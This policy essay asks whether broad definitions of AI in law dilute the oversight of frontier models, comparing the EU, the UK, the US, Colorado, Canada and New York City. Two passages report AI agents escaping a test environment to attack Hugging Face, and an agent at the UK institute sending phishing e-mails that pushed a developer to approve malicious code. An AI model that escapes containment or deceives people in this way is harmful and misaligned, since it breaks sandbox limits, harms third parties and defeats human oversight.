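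### The Hugging Face breach and the exemption for testing

In mid-July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan explains that the agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations during tests.

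The Act's rules on systemic risk are meant for this kind of danger, and critics quickly blamed the AI Office. According to Uuk, Voss said that enforcement was not at the level he would like and that the Commission's ways of working did not suit such fast-moving events. But the Office could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything in July, because legislators had postponed its enforcement powers until 2 August.

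A more lasting difficulty is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The *New York Times* investigation found that this left it unclear how the Act could be enforced over the breach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) say that the research exemption puts testing out of the Office's reach.

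Virkkunen takes the opposite view. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), she says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and the EU has the tools it needs to deal with AI that gets out of control. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If a company already sells a model, its duties to reduce that model's risks and keep it secure already apply, and it is harder to describe a test of the model as research before release. That argument would not cover a model the company had never released, and a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

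The Office has gone ahead without waiting for a court. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews describes this as an investigation of both companies, which Constantin's outlet had not independently confirmed. Requests for information normally come before formal proceedings and don't establish that anyone has broken the law.

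The breach is weak evidence for the dilution claim, because the main obstacle was a gap in coverage. Under Schuett's division of scope into what, whom, where and when, the Act is broad about what it covers but, for testing, narrow about when it applies. Doubling the safety team or removing autocorrect from the definition of AI would not settle whether the exemption applies. Legislators could amend the exemption, or a court could interpret it.

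Lack of staff is a separate problem. The same *New York Times* report says that limited staff and budget have hampered enforcement, along with fears about competitiveness. If a court accepts Virkkunen's reading, the Office will have to look inside companies' laboratories as well as at the models they sell, and that will take more people who understand how developers run their tests.

### Britain and the United States

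The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 without any AI statute. The institute tests advanced models and is not a regulator. In December 2024, when the AI Office had about 85 staff, Voss put the institute's staff at more than 150, all working on advanced AI. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. A Bloomberg column republished by Mint in September 2026 puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100.

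A government can build expertise on frontier models without a broad law. The British institute acquired more of it, and faster, than the EU did with one. This is the best evidence against a strong version of the institution-building reply. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that he found it hard to understand why the EU had been so much less ambitious.

The comparison also supports the dilution claim less than it first appears to, because much of the British advantage comes from how the institute recruits. It can hire people of nearly any nationality, pay more than ordinary civil service salaries and avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU could copy some of these arrangements without changing the scope of the AI Act.

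The American case supports the same conclusion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to the British institute, has no broad AI statute to enforce either, and its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Bloomberg column. The British institute gets about nine times as much at the exchange rate Transformer used, so two agencies with a similarly narrow focus have very different resources. Political interest in the subject probably affects an agency's resources more than the breadth of its remit does, although three cases are too few to prove much.

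The British institute lacks legal power, so its access to models depends on agreements with the companies. Those agreements were enough for it to test Anthropic's Mythos model early, when the company was restricting access because of the model's hacking abilities. The EU's cybersecurity agency also received an offer of access, and Virkkunen stressed that from August 2026 companies would have to grant access where the AI Office needed it.

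An incident at the institute shows both the value of its technical staff and the limits of its powers. Wright reports that between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in its cybersecurity tests took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and sent targeted phishing e-mails to persuade a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute's security team noticed the traffic leaving its network, contained the incident in about an hour, and published a report within days. A regulator with few technical staff might have struggled to do that. But the institute could not have required Anthropic to change the model.

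The EU has the opposite combination, with strong legal powers and a smaller technical team. The argument that broad laws help build institutions is more convincing about powers than about expertise, because powers have to come from a statute, though not necessarily a broad one. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents but imposes no duties on the makers of ordinary software. At the federal level, where no such duty was in place, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it wanted to report incidents to the government and would propose how to do so.

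### The opposite worry

Some people who follow the AI Office fear that frontier models will draw its effort away from other work. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told the press that the Commission must resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. The Swedish news site Dagens PS reported her view that enforcement should consider the full range of risks rather than follow headlines.

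Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter on enforcement, wants nearly the reverse. She told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, so the Office should concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models. She also warned it not to neglect biological risks just because no visible accident has happened yet. She didn't call for a narrower definition of AI, and the Office can set these priorities under the current law.

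Both think the Office has too few people, but they disagree about which work should be short-staffed. Someone who cares most about discrimination or consumer protection could reasonably blame a law with special rules for frontier models for spreading staff too thin, since an incident like the Hugging Face breach can occupy senior officials for months while complaints about ordinary products wait.

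Events in the first months fit Lazaro Cabrera's worry somewhat better than the dilution claim. The Commission finished the procedures for models before those for other systems, called its experts together to discuss loss of control, and questioned the leading developers about security within weeks of gaining the power to do so. But it was easy to put frontier models first in this period, because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 and the AI Office has had little to enforce on hiring or credit tools. After that date, a frontier developer that offers its chatbot for screening job applicants will answer to the Office for both the chatbot and the model. The officials who know that company best could then be handling a discrimination case and a safety case against it at the same time.

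## Whether broad bills use up political support for frontier rules

The political version of the dilution claim is that, before any regulator exists, a broad bill may lose votes that frontier rules need. It can also run short of time, because the exemptions and amendments that placate companies are slow to draft and most legislatures work to a fixed calendar. If the bill fails for lack of votes or time, any frontier rules in it fail too.

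Whether broadening a bill loses votes overall depends on how many members it attracts as well as how many it drives away. Suppose a bill that covers only frontier models has 52 votes in a chamber of 100, and its sponsor adds rules for hiring software. If ten members withdraw their support because employers in their districts complain, the bill has 42 votes and fails because of the hiring rules. But those rules may also attract members who care about discrimination and had little interest in frontier AI. If 15 of them join after the ten leave, the bill has 57 votes and passes.

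*The case for targeted regulation*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in October 2024, states the worry about lost support most clearly. Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months against catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people build biological weapons. It wanted laws that make developers publish safety policies and the results of risk evaluations. It also wanted those laws to be as "surgical" as possible, and warned that one of the worst outcomes for the cause would be for people to link necessary safety rules with "burdensome or illogical rules".

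Anthropic also argued against regulating AI by its uses. The same consumer chatbot can write code, summarise documents or help with an attack, so Anthropic thought lawmakers should regulate the model instead. It also thought models would be easier to track, because training one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. But Anthropic didn't mention the legal definition of AI when it warned about burdensome rules, and a badly designed frontier law could do the same damage as a law that covers autocorrect.

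A failed broad bill supports the dilution claim only if its breadth caused the opposition and its failure set back frontier rules, either because the bill contained them or because the backlash spread to other bills. Most of the well-known failures don't meet both conditions.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

The best evidence that a broad definition of AI can cause political trouble comes from Colorado. In May 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, which required companies to guard against discrimination by "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, the bill passed 28–7 in the Senate and 41–22 in the House, where about six Democrats joined most Republicans in opposing it. Its Democratic sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told the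 Senate that the bill had started with "a much broader scope of technologies".

Rodriguez had written the bill with a Connecticut senator, and they hoped other states would copy it. But Connecticut's governor threatened to veto his state's version. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that Colorado's lawmakers passed theirs a day later, on the last day of the session.

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that the bill's definition of AI could describe all software (Colorado Sun, 2024). It also objected that customers could appeal any unfavourable decision, because they would have no way of knowing whether discrimination had caused it. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in 2026. In his signing letter, he called it a "complex compliance regime for all developers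 and deployers of AI" (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*).

Four weeks later Polis, Rodriguez and the state's attorney general published an open letter to businesses (State of Colorado, 2024). They acknowledged complaints that an "overly broad definition of AI", together with duties to disclose information in advance, could impose prohibitive costs, and they promised to limit the definition to "the most high-risk systems". In doing so they confused the definition of AI with the set of systems that carry duties, because the 2024 law already applied its heavy duties only to high-risk systems.

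Legislators did not keep the promise as written. They failed to amend the law in 2025, though a special session delayed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado, claiming that the law violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

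Rodriguez introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34–1 and 57–6. The bill covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output" that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Its duties apply to systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and insurance. The bill does not rely on the term "artificial intelligence" to decide which systems those are.

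This wording doesn't require the software to learn or infer anything. A simple points-based scoring form for job applicants probably isn't AI under the EU Act, but Colorado's law could cover it if an employer uses the scores to choose whom to hire. The replacement covers at least as many kinds of software as the old law, and relies on how the software is used to exclude trivial tools.

The amended Colorado law imposes much lighter duties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for strong privacy law, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators removed the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Companies still have to tell people when technology covered by the law plays a part in an important decision,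 explain its role if the decision goes against them, and let them ask for a human review.

Lawyers describe the scope of Colorado's new law differently. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, says it "retains broad applicability", while National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls it narrower than the original. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the law covers many kinds of software but only when they materially influence a decision. Opposition in the House fell from 22 members to six after legislators cut the duties, although the technical definition stayed broad.

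The duties had changed, but legislators also faced a lawsuit, federal pressure and a June deadline, all of which gave them reasons to accept almost any compromise. Rodriguez had also become more cautious. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes him as saying that the 2024 law was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time.

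Colorado's failure did not directly harm frontier rules, because the 2024 law was about discrimination and had no duties aimed at catastrophic risk. It may have put them at risk indirectly. EPIC writes that the law became a prime target for the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws, and that Polis publicly supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That moratorium could have blocked California's frontier law as well. A broad law in one state could therefore hurt a narrow law in another, but so far this hasn't happened. The US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop the moratorium from a budget bill, and California, New York and Illinois went on to adopt frontier laws.

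### Virginia, Canada and the EU's high-risk rules

Virginia's House Bill 2094, a lighter version of the Colorado law, passed narrowly, by 51–47 in the House and 21–19 in the Senate, according to the law firm Gentry Locke. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. In his veto message (Virginia Governor's Office, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he argued that existing laws already protect consumers and that the bill would be especially onerous for small firms without large legal departments. He did not object to its definition of AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had urged the veto, mainly because nobody had properly studied how the bill's liability and impact assessment rules would affect small businesses.

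The bill's sponsors had already tried to narrow it. A version of the text from the Virginia General Assembly exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already done. These exemptions did not win over the Chamber, and they lost the bill support on the other side. EPIC welcomed the veto in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) because it thought the loopholes would have made the law almost meaningless. But another advocacy group, the Transparency Coalition, saw the bill as a good foundation for later rules, according to Andrews's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (2025). Sponsors who narrow a bill to gain votes should expect to lose some support elsewhere.

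The chief sponsor was Michelle Maldonado (Virginia Public Access Project, 2025). She also appears to have written the Center for Data Innovation paper arguing for tighter definitions of "frontier model". The paper treats frontier rules and rules against discrimination as separate layers, because frontier rules apply to how companies build a model and discrimination rules to how people use one. On this view, a state that wants both can pass two laws, so a fight over hiring software need not hold up the frontier law.

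In 2022, the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as the third part of a bill that would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. AIDA left the definition of "high-impact" AI systems to later regulations, and critics complained that this made the law impossible to judge. In late 2023, the minister in charge proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose AI systems. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the session of Parliament ended.

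AIDA is the clearest example of rules for general-purpose AI failing because the bill containing them stalled. But the delay had much to do with the bill's privacy part, which the parliamentary committee was working through first. A narrower definition of AI would not have shortened the arguments over privacy, though a separate AI bill might have avoided them. The general lesson is about how many subjects a government puts in one bill, not how it defines AI.

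Canada's next attempt was more specific. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, reports that the government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026 to give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. The bill targets a product that people worry about now, so its narrow scope does not necessarily mean it focuses on frontier risks.

The EU delayed the broad part of its AI law but not the frontier part. Help Net Security reports that legislators postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. When the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed were late and that many countries had not set up their authorities. Legislators did not change the definition of an AI system.

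The Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, as originally planned. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause on both these rules and the rules for high-risk systems. Legislators delayed only the high-risk rules. They had given the two parts of the Act different start dates, so they could postpone one without changing the other.

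| Broad measure | Outcome | Main reason | Did critics attack the definition of AI? | Effect on frontier rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIDA | Lapsed in January 2025 | Parliament's session ended | Partly, but mostly the undefined "high-impact" category | Proposed duties for general-purpose AI lapsed too |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Vetoed in March 2025 | Burden on small firms | Not in the veto message | None in the bill |
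| Colorado SB 24-205 | Delayed, then replaced in May 2026 | Cost to businesses and a lawsuit | Yes | None in the bill |
| EU high-risk rules | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Standards and authorities not ready | Early critics did, but it did not cause the delay | Model rules went ahead |

Colorado is the only case in the table where officials acknowledged a complaint about the definition as a reason to change the law, and Canada is the only one that lost a frontier-related provision.

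### A narrow bill that failed and one that passed

California's SB 1047 was vetoed despite its narrow scope, which suggests that broad scope is not the main thing that turns legislators and companies against AI bills. The bill covered only very expensive models, and versions of them that someone had spent at least $10 million developing further, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Michigan Public (2024) reports that legislators passed it overwhelmingly. It would have made developers liable for harms their models caused, required them to be able to shut a model down, set up a state Board of Frontier Models, and put duties on companies that rent out computing power.

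Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and one of his main reasons was that it was too narrow. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

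JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports, despite its headline, that Governor Newsom found the bill insufficiently broad. Both descriptions fit, because Newsom thought the bill covered too few models but regulated too much of what those models do. He wanted lawmakers to consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The EU's high-risk rules and the Colorado law, which critics of broad regulation dislike, take a similar approach.

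Newsom's veto message was a public justification, so he may have had other reasons. In it, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Anthropic said SB 1047 failed because it had not won the support of "a critical mass of stakeholders". Companies can oppose a bill even when its definition leaves them out. Many of SB 1047's opponents were start-ups and investors whose own models were far too small to be covered, but who feared that developers would stop releasing large models for others to build on.

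The bill's narrow scope didn't spare its sponsor from amendments either. Five weeks before the veto, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It thought the benefits now "likely" outweighed the costs but said it was not certain. A few wealthy companies can take up as much of a sponsor's time as thousands of small ones.

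A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to models above the same computing-power threshold. If narrow coverage had been his decisive objection, he would have had the same reason to veto the new bill. The duties changed much more than the scope, since SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no new board to oversee frontier developers and no broad liability for harm.

After the veto, Newsom had also assembled a group of academics and industry experts to make recommendations. Anthropic (2025) referred to the group's advice and the lessons of SB 1047 when it endorsed SB 53.

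California kept a narrow scope and Colorado a wide one, but in both states a bill that had failed or stalled went through after its sponsors removed its heaviest duties. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that companies and governors care more about what a law requires than about how it defines AI. Mendeloff's argument about workplace hazards supports the same conclusion.

Other states followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally had a minimum training cost and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation reports that legislators replaced both provisions with California's language in March 2026. Illinois adopted a matching definition in Senate Bill 315, and a draft bill in the US House of Representatives uses the same one.

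Four of the five frontier measures discussed here (SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the EU's model rules) are now law, while all four broad measures lapsed, died, or were postponed or cut back. This seems to favour the dilution claim, though other differences between the two groups weaken the comparison somewhat. The American frontier laws that passed are light, mostly requiring developers to publish and report information. The broad measures put heavier duties on far more companies, and their supporters were mostly trying to prevent unfair decisions about jobs and loans, which a frontier law would not have done.

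### How frontier rules got into the EU Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models exist because a broad bill was already moving through the legislature. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that included duties for developers of the models behind such products. Negotiators agreed on the final rules that December.

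In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. For a few weeks this dispute over frontier rules put the whole Act in doubt, whereas the dilution claim predicts that a broad bill will endanger the frontier rules.

Without the AI Act, frontier rules would have needed a new proposal from the Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. A separate frontier law proposed in 2023 would still have been under negotiation during the European elections of June 2024. It would then have faced a new Parliament and a Commission more worried about competitiveness, and might never have passed.

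The EU AI Act shows that a sponsor can use a broad bill's progress to pass frontier rules, though the bill's delays can also cause those rules to fail. It doesn't show that broad bills generally help frontier rules, because the timing was lucky. ChatGPT appeared when the Act had momentum but was not yet final.

### Britain's promised frontier bill

The British government started with a narrow plan and widened it. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. After it won, ministers planned a short bill that would have required those companies to let the government's AI Security Institute test their models.

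British ministers didn't introduce the bill. In early 2025 the press reported that they were holding back to stay in step with the new Trump administration and because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a "comprehensive" AI bill, also covering copyright, in the next session of Parliament. Artists and members of the House of Lords had been fighting the government over the use of creative work to train AI.

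This is probably the best evidence for the political version of the claim. Copyright is a dispute between two large industries, and a bill that has to settle it will be harder to write and pass than one about safety tests. But the first delay came before the government widened its plans, and the reasons it gave were American politics and investment, so the wider scope may have prolonged the delay without starting it. As in Canada, the added difficulty came from a second subject, and a narrow definition of AI would not have removed the copyright dispute.

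In autumn 2026 Britain still had no frontier law, and some members of the Lords were trying to get parts of one into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An article on Mondaq describes how that bill was growing. The government had proposed 64 amendments, and one peer, Lord Holmes, another 48. Lord Tarassenko had proposed three on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, which he justified partly by the July attack on Hugging Face.

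Some people in government did not want the bill to become an omnibus, and ministers were rejecting calls for a single regulator. The bill could end up with no frontier powers, or its sponsors could spend months on the other amendments. But the attempt shows that support for frontier rules can grow suddenly after an accident, and that people who want such rules will then try to add them to whatever bill is already under consideration.

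### Does attention to one danger reduce concern about another?

The political version of the claim is that broad bills use up a limited supply of support for frontier rules. Legislators' time is certainly limited. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether public concern is limited in the same way.

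Some critics make the reverse of the dilution claim, arguing that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi responded to this argument with three online survey experiments, which had a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about how worried they were.

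Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. Participants were generally much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

The dilution claim is that attention to everyday AI reduces support for frontier rules, but the experiments' main result is about the effect in the other direction. The participants were also members of the public who had just read a few headlines. A legislator who has spent a year negotiating a law on hiring software may well have no energy left for a second AI bill, however worried she is. The study came out before AI agents attacked real companies in 2026, and those attacks may have changed how people rank these dangers.

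The participants' greater concern about present harms still matters for the vote example. If voters care more about unfair decisions than about catastrophe, a bill that deals with both may attract more public support than a frontier-only bill. That support wouldn't cancel out lobbying by covered companies, but it is a reason to doubt that each extension of a bill loses votes overall.

### Who gains from a narrow scope

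Companies that make or use ordinary software gain most from a narrow definition, because it frees them from the law. The Colorado Technology Association directly served its members' interests when it complained that the definition could describe all software. The benefit to frontier developers is less obvious, since a narrow frontier law targets them, but they would face fewer kinds of duty, and perhaps a law that resembles what they already do. Anthropic called its own safety policy a prototype for regulation, so a law on that model would probably burden it less than a competitor without such a policy.

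Some companies prefer broader laws. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun that Colorado's 2024 bill basically originated in model legislation written by a company that sells human-resources software. Workday, which sells such software, said it had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado, though it praised the law as a "critical first step". A large vendor that already checks its products for bias may welcome a law that makes smaller competitors do the same.

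Companies and their trade groups can still be right that a definition covers too much, and anyone can check this against the text of the law. In India, for example, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on 30 October 2026 whose definition closely resembles the EU's. According to Mint's *Trai proposes mandatory AI policies, incident reporting for telcos*, a designated officer in each telecom company would have to approve the use of any AI system. Financial Express' *TRAI proposes board-level AI oversight for telcos* reports that companies would also have to keep an inventory of all their AI systems, including retired ones, and could not use any system missing from it.

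Under TRAI's draft rules, a spam filter on a telecom company's e-mail would need an approval and an entry in the inventory. The draft sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, but these two duties apply to all of them. Software companies have an obvious reason to ask TRAI for a narrower definition, and here the request would be fair, because the definition itself triggers the duties. TRAI extended the deadline for comments to 4 December after some companies and groups asked for more time (TelecomTalk, *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm*, 2026).

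Narrowing the Indian definition would not improve frontier oversight. TRAI's draft deals with telecom networks, and its approvals and inventories would take up far more of the companies' time than the regulator's. If a trade group argued that a narrower definition would let TRAI concentrate on the most dangerous AI, it would have to show which staff would move and what they would do instead.

A sponsor may gain little support by narrowing a bill if its opponents have a financial interest in avoiding regulation of any kind. These companies may ask for a narrow definition and then oppose the narrow bill too, as OpenAI and industry groups did with SB 53. A legislator who removes hiring software from a bill to save its frontier rules could first ask those companies to commit to supporting what remains.

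## Whether narrow definitions allow escape by relabelling

The other main reply to the dilution claim is that narrow definitions reward relabelling, which means renaming, redesigning or restructuring a system or company so that it falls outside a legal definition. A legislator who narrows a bill to win votes may also make the law easier for companies to avoid. If dangerous systems escape the law this way, a narrow definition could weaken oversight of them more than an overworked regulator would.

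Suppose a law covers only machine-learning tools that make hiring decisions, and an employer uses one to rank job applicants. The employer could rename the tool "decision support", because a recruiter makes the final decision. It could replace the software with a form that gives fixed points for degrees and experience. Or it could use the software only for jobs in places the law doesn't cover. The developer of a large AI model has similar options, such as splitting a training run between two companies.

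Relabelling weakens oversight only where the danger remains after the law stops applying. Renaming software leaves applicants facing the same system without the law's protection, but redesigning it may remove the danger as well as the legal duty. If legislators worried that nobody could explain a learned ranker's scores, replacing it with a form that awards fixed points solves the problem, and the law has worked. If they worried about unfair rejections, the form may be just as unfair.

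### Bryson's case for breadth

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argued against a narrow definition in the EU's AI Act in a March 2022 *Wired* essay, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*. EU governments were then discussing a narrower definition than the Commission's. According to a summary by the Hertie School, she objected to restricting the term to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent, because some systems could then escape oversight. She wanted a simple, broad definition, which she thought would encourage people to build AI that is clear and easy to maintain.

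The summary also quotes her warning that a bad definition "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system. Or third." The school applies this warning to definitions that are too broad, but the problem is easier to see with a narrow one. Suppose a hospital's best tool for allocating beds is a machine-learning model and its second-best is a spreadsheet formula. If the law covers only the model, the hospital can save money by switching to the formula, leaving patients with a worse tool that nobody oversees. Covering both would remove the legal reason to switch. A broad law could do similar damage, though, if its duties were so heavy that the hospital gave up software altogether.

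Bryson explained her view of breadth more fully in an interview with Derivry (2022), *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. She defined intelligence as turning context into action, and artificial intelligence as the part of it that someone builds on purpose. On this definition a thermostat is intelligent, "but not very". She saw no harm in the Act covering it, because the maker of a low-risk system would only have to make sure nobody mistakes it for a person. She cited the Commission's estimate that the Act would apply to around 10% of AI products, or maybe 20%. She thought other companies would adopt some of the same record-keeping anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits.

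Bryson isn't a neutral judge of the Act. She advised on it from its earliest stages and, in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), calls it a "rock-solid" piece of legislation. But her point about workload is consistent with the EU's duty tiers, since a spam filter falls under the Act yet creates almost no work for officials.

A broad definition helps when it covers tools with serious uses, because a company then can't avoid the high-risk duties by arguing that its CV ranker is too simple to be AI. Covering thermostats protects no one if their makers have no duties. The final EU definition still leaves some room for escape, because a form that awards fixed points probably falls outside the Act, though not necessarily outside Colorado's 2026 law.

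Relabelling wouldn't help a frontier developer much, because nobody could plausibly argue that a model like the one behind ChatGPT isn't AI, even under a narrow general definition. Bryson's argument is therefore mainly a reason to define AI broadly in laws about hiring, credit or medicine. It applies to frontier oversight only if a law also sets out a separate category for the most capable models, and companies can avoid that category by means other than relabelling.

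### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on how companies treat a narrow definition comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The audit compares how often a tool advances people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the men's, 40% / 50%, or 0.8. The city sets no minimum, but US federal agencies use 0.8 as a rule of thumb and treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer that publishes a low ratio to comply with the city's law may therefore give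 federal investigators or a rejected applicant's lawyer a reason to act.

The technical part of the definition is broad. It covers tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But a tool counts only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

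An employer could stay outside the law by giving the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 40% and references 20%. If it raised the score's weight to 41% and cut the interview's to 39%, it would need an audit. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and an applicant has no way of knowing how either weighs the score.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) examined how the definition came about, reading the 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules. Thirteen came from civil-society organisations, many of which wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. The researchers also point out that the rules leave out tools whose weights a person sets by hand, even if that person chose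 the weights in order to discriminate.

Researchers interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists, and concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The auditors had some reason to complain, since a wider law would bring them more business, and some of the researchers had submitted comments. But the text of the rules supports the main complaint, because it lets an employer change its legal status without changing its software.

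### What silence can show

The largest early test of compliance was *Null Compliance* (2024), in which 155 Cornell students searched for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023 they checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Eighteen employers had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

These numbers don't show widespread evasion, the researchers explain, because an outsider can't tell whether a silent employer is breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance". The employer may have no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. It may have sent its notices by e-mail, or put the documents where the students didn't find them.

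Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. That rate is weak evidence of how well the law works, because nobody knows how many of the employers used a tool that it covers. If 10% did, about 27 should have published an audit and roughly half complied, which would make the law moderately successful. If 50% did, about 134 should have published one and only a tenth complied, which would mean that almost all of them ignored the law.

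Consumer Reports wrote to companies on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said it still used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city to comply. Another employer on the students' list had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool. Some employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to escape the law.

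The published audits also look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios they contained, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fail that test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. If those accounts are typical, many of the employers that published no audit know they are covered and prefer the city's fine to the risk of a federal case, and a broader definition wouldn't change that choice.

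Later searches found more audits, but still from few employers. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had estimated that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used applicant-tracking software, but not all of them necessarily used a tool the law covers, since tracking software may only store applications.

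In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, described clients that gave up AI in hiring because of the law. They feared that without it they would reach fewer diverse candidates, since firms in fields like private equity often recruit through alumni networks and word of mouth. This is close to the move to a second-best system that Bryson warned about, except that these employers went back to people. The evidence is Schulman's account of what clients told him, and no one measured whether their hiring became fairer or less fair.

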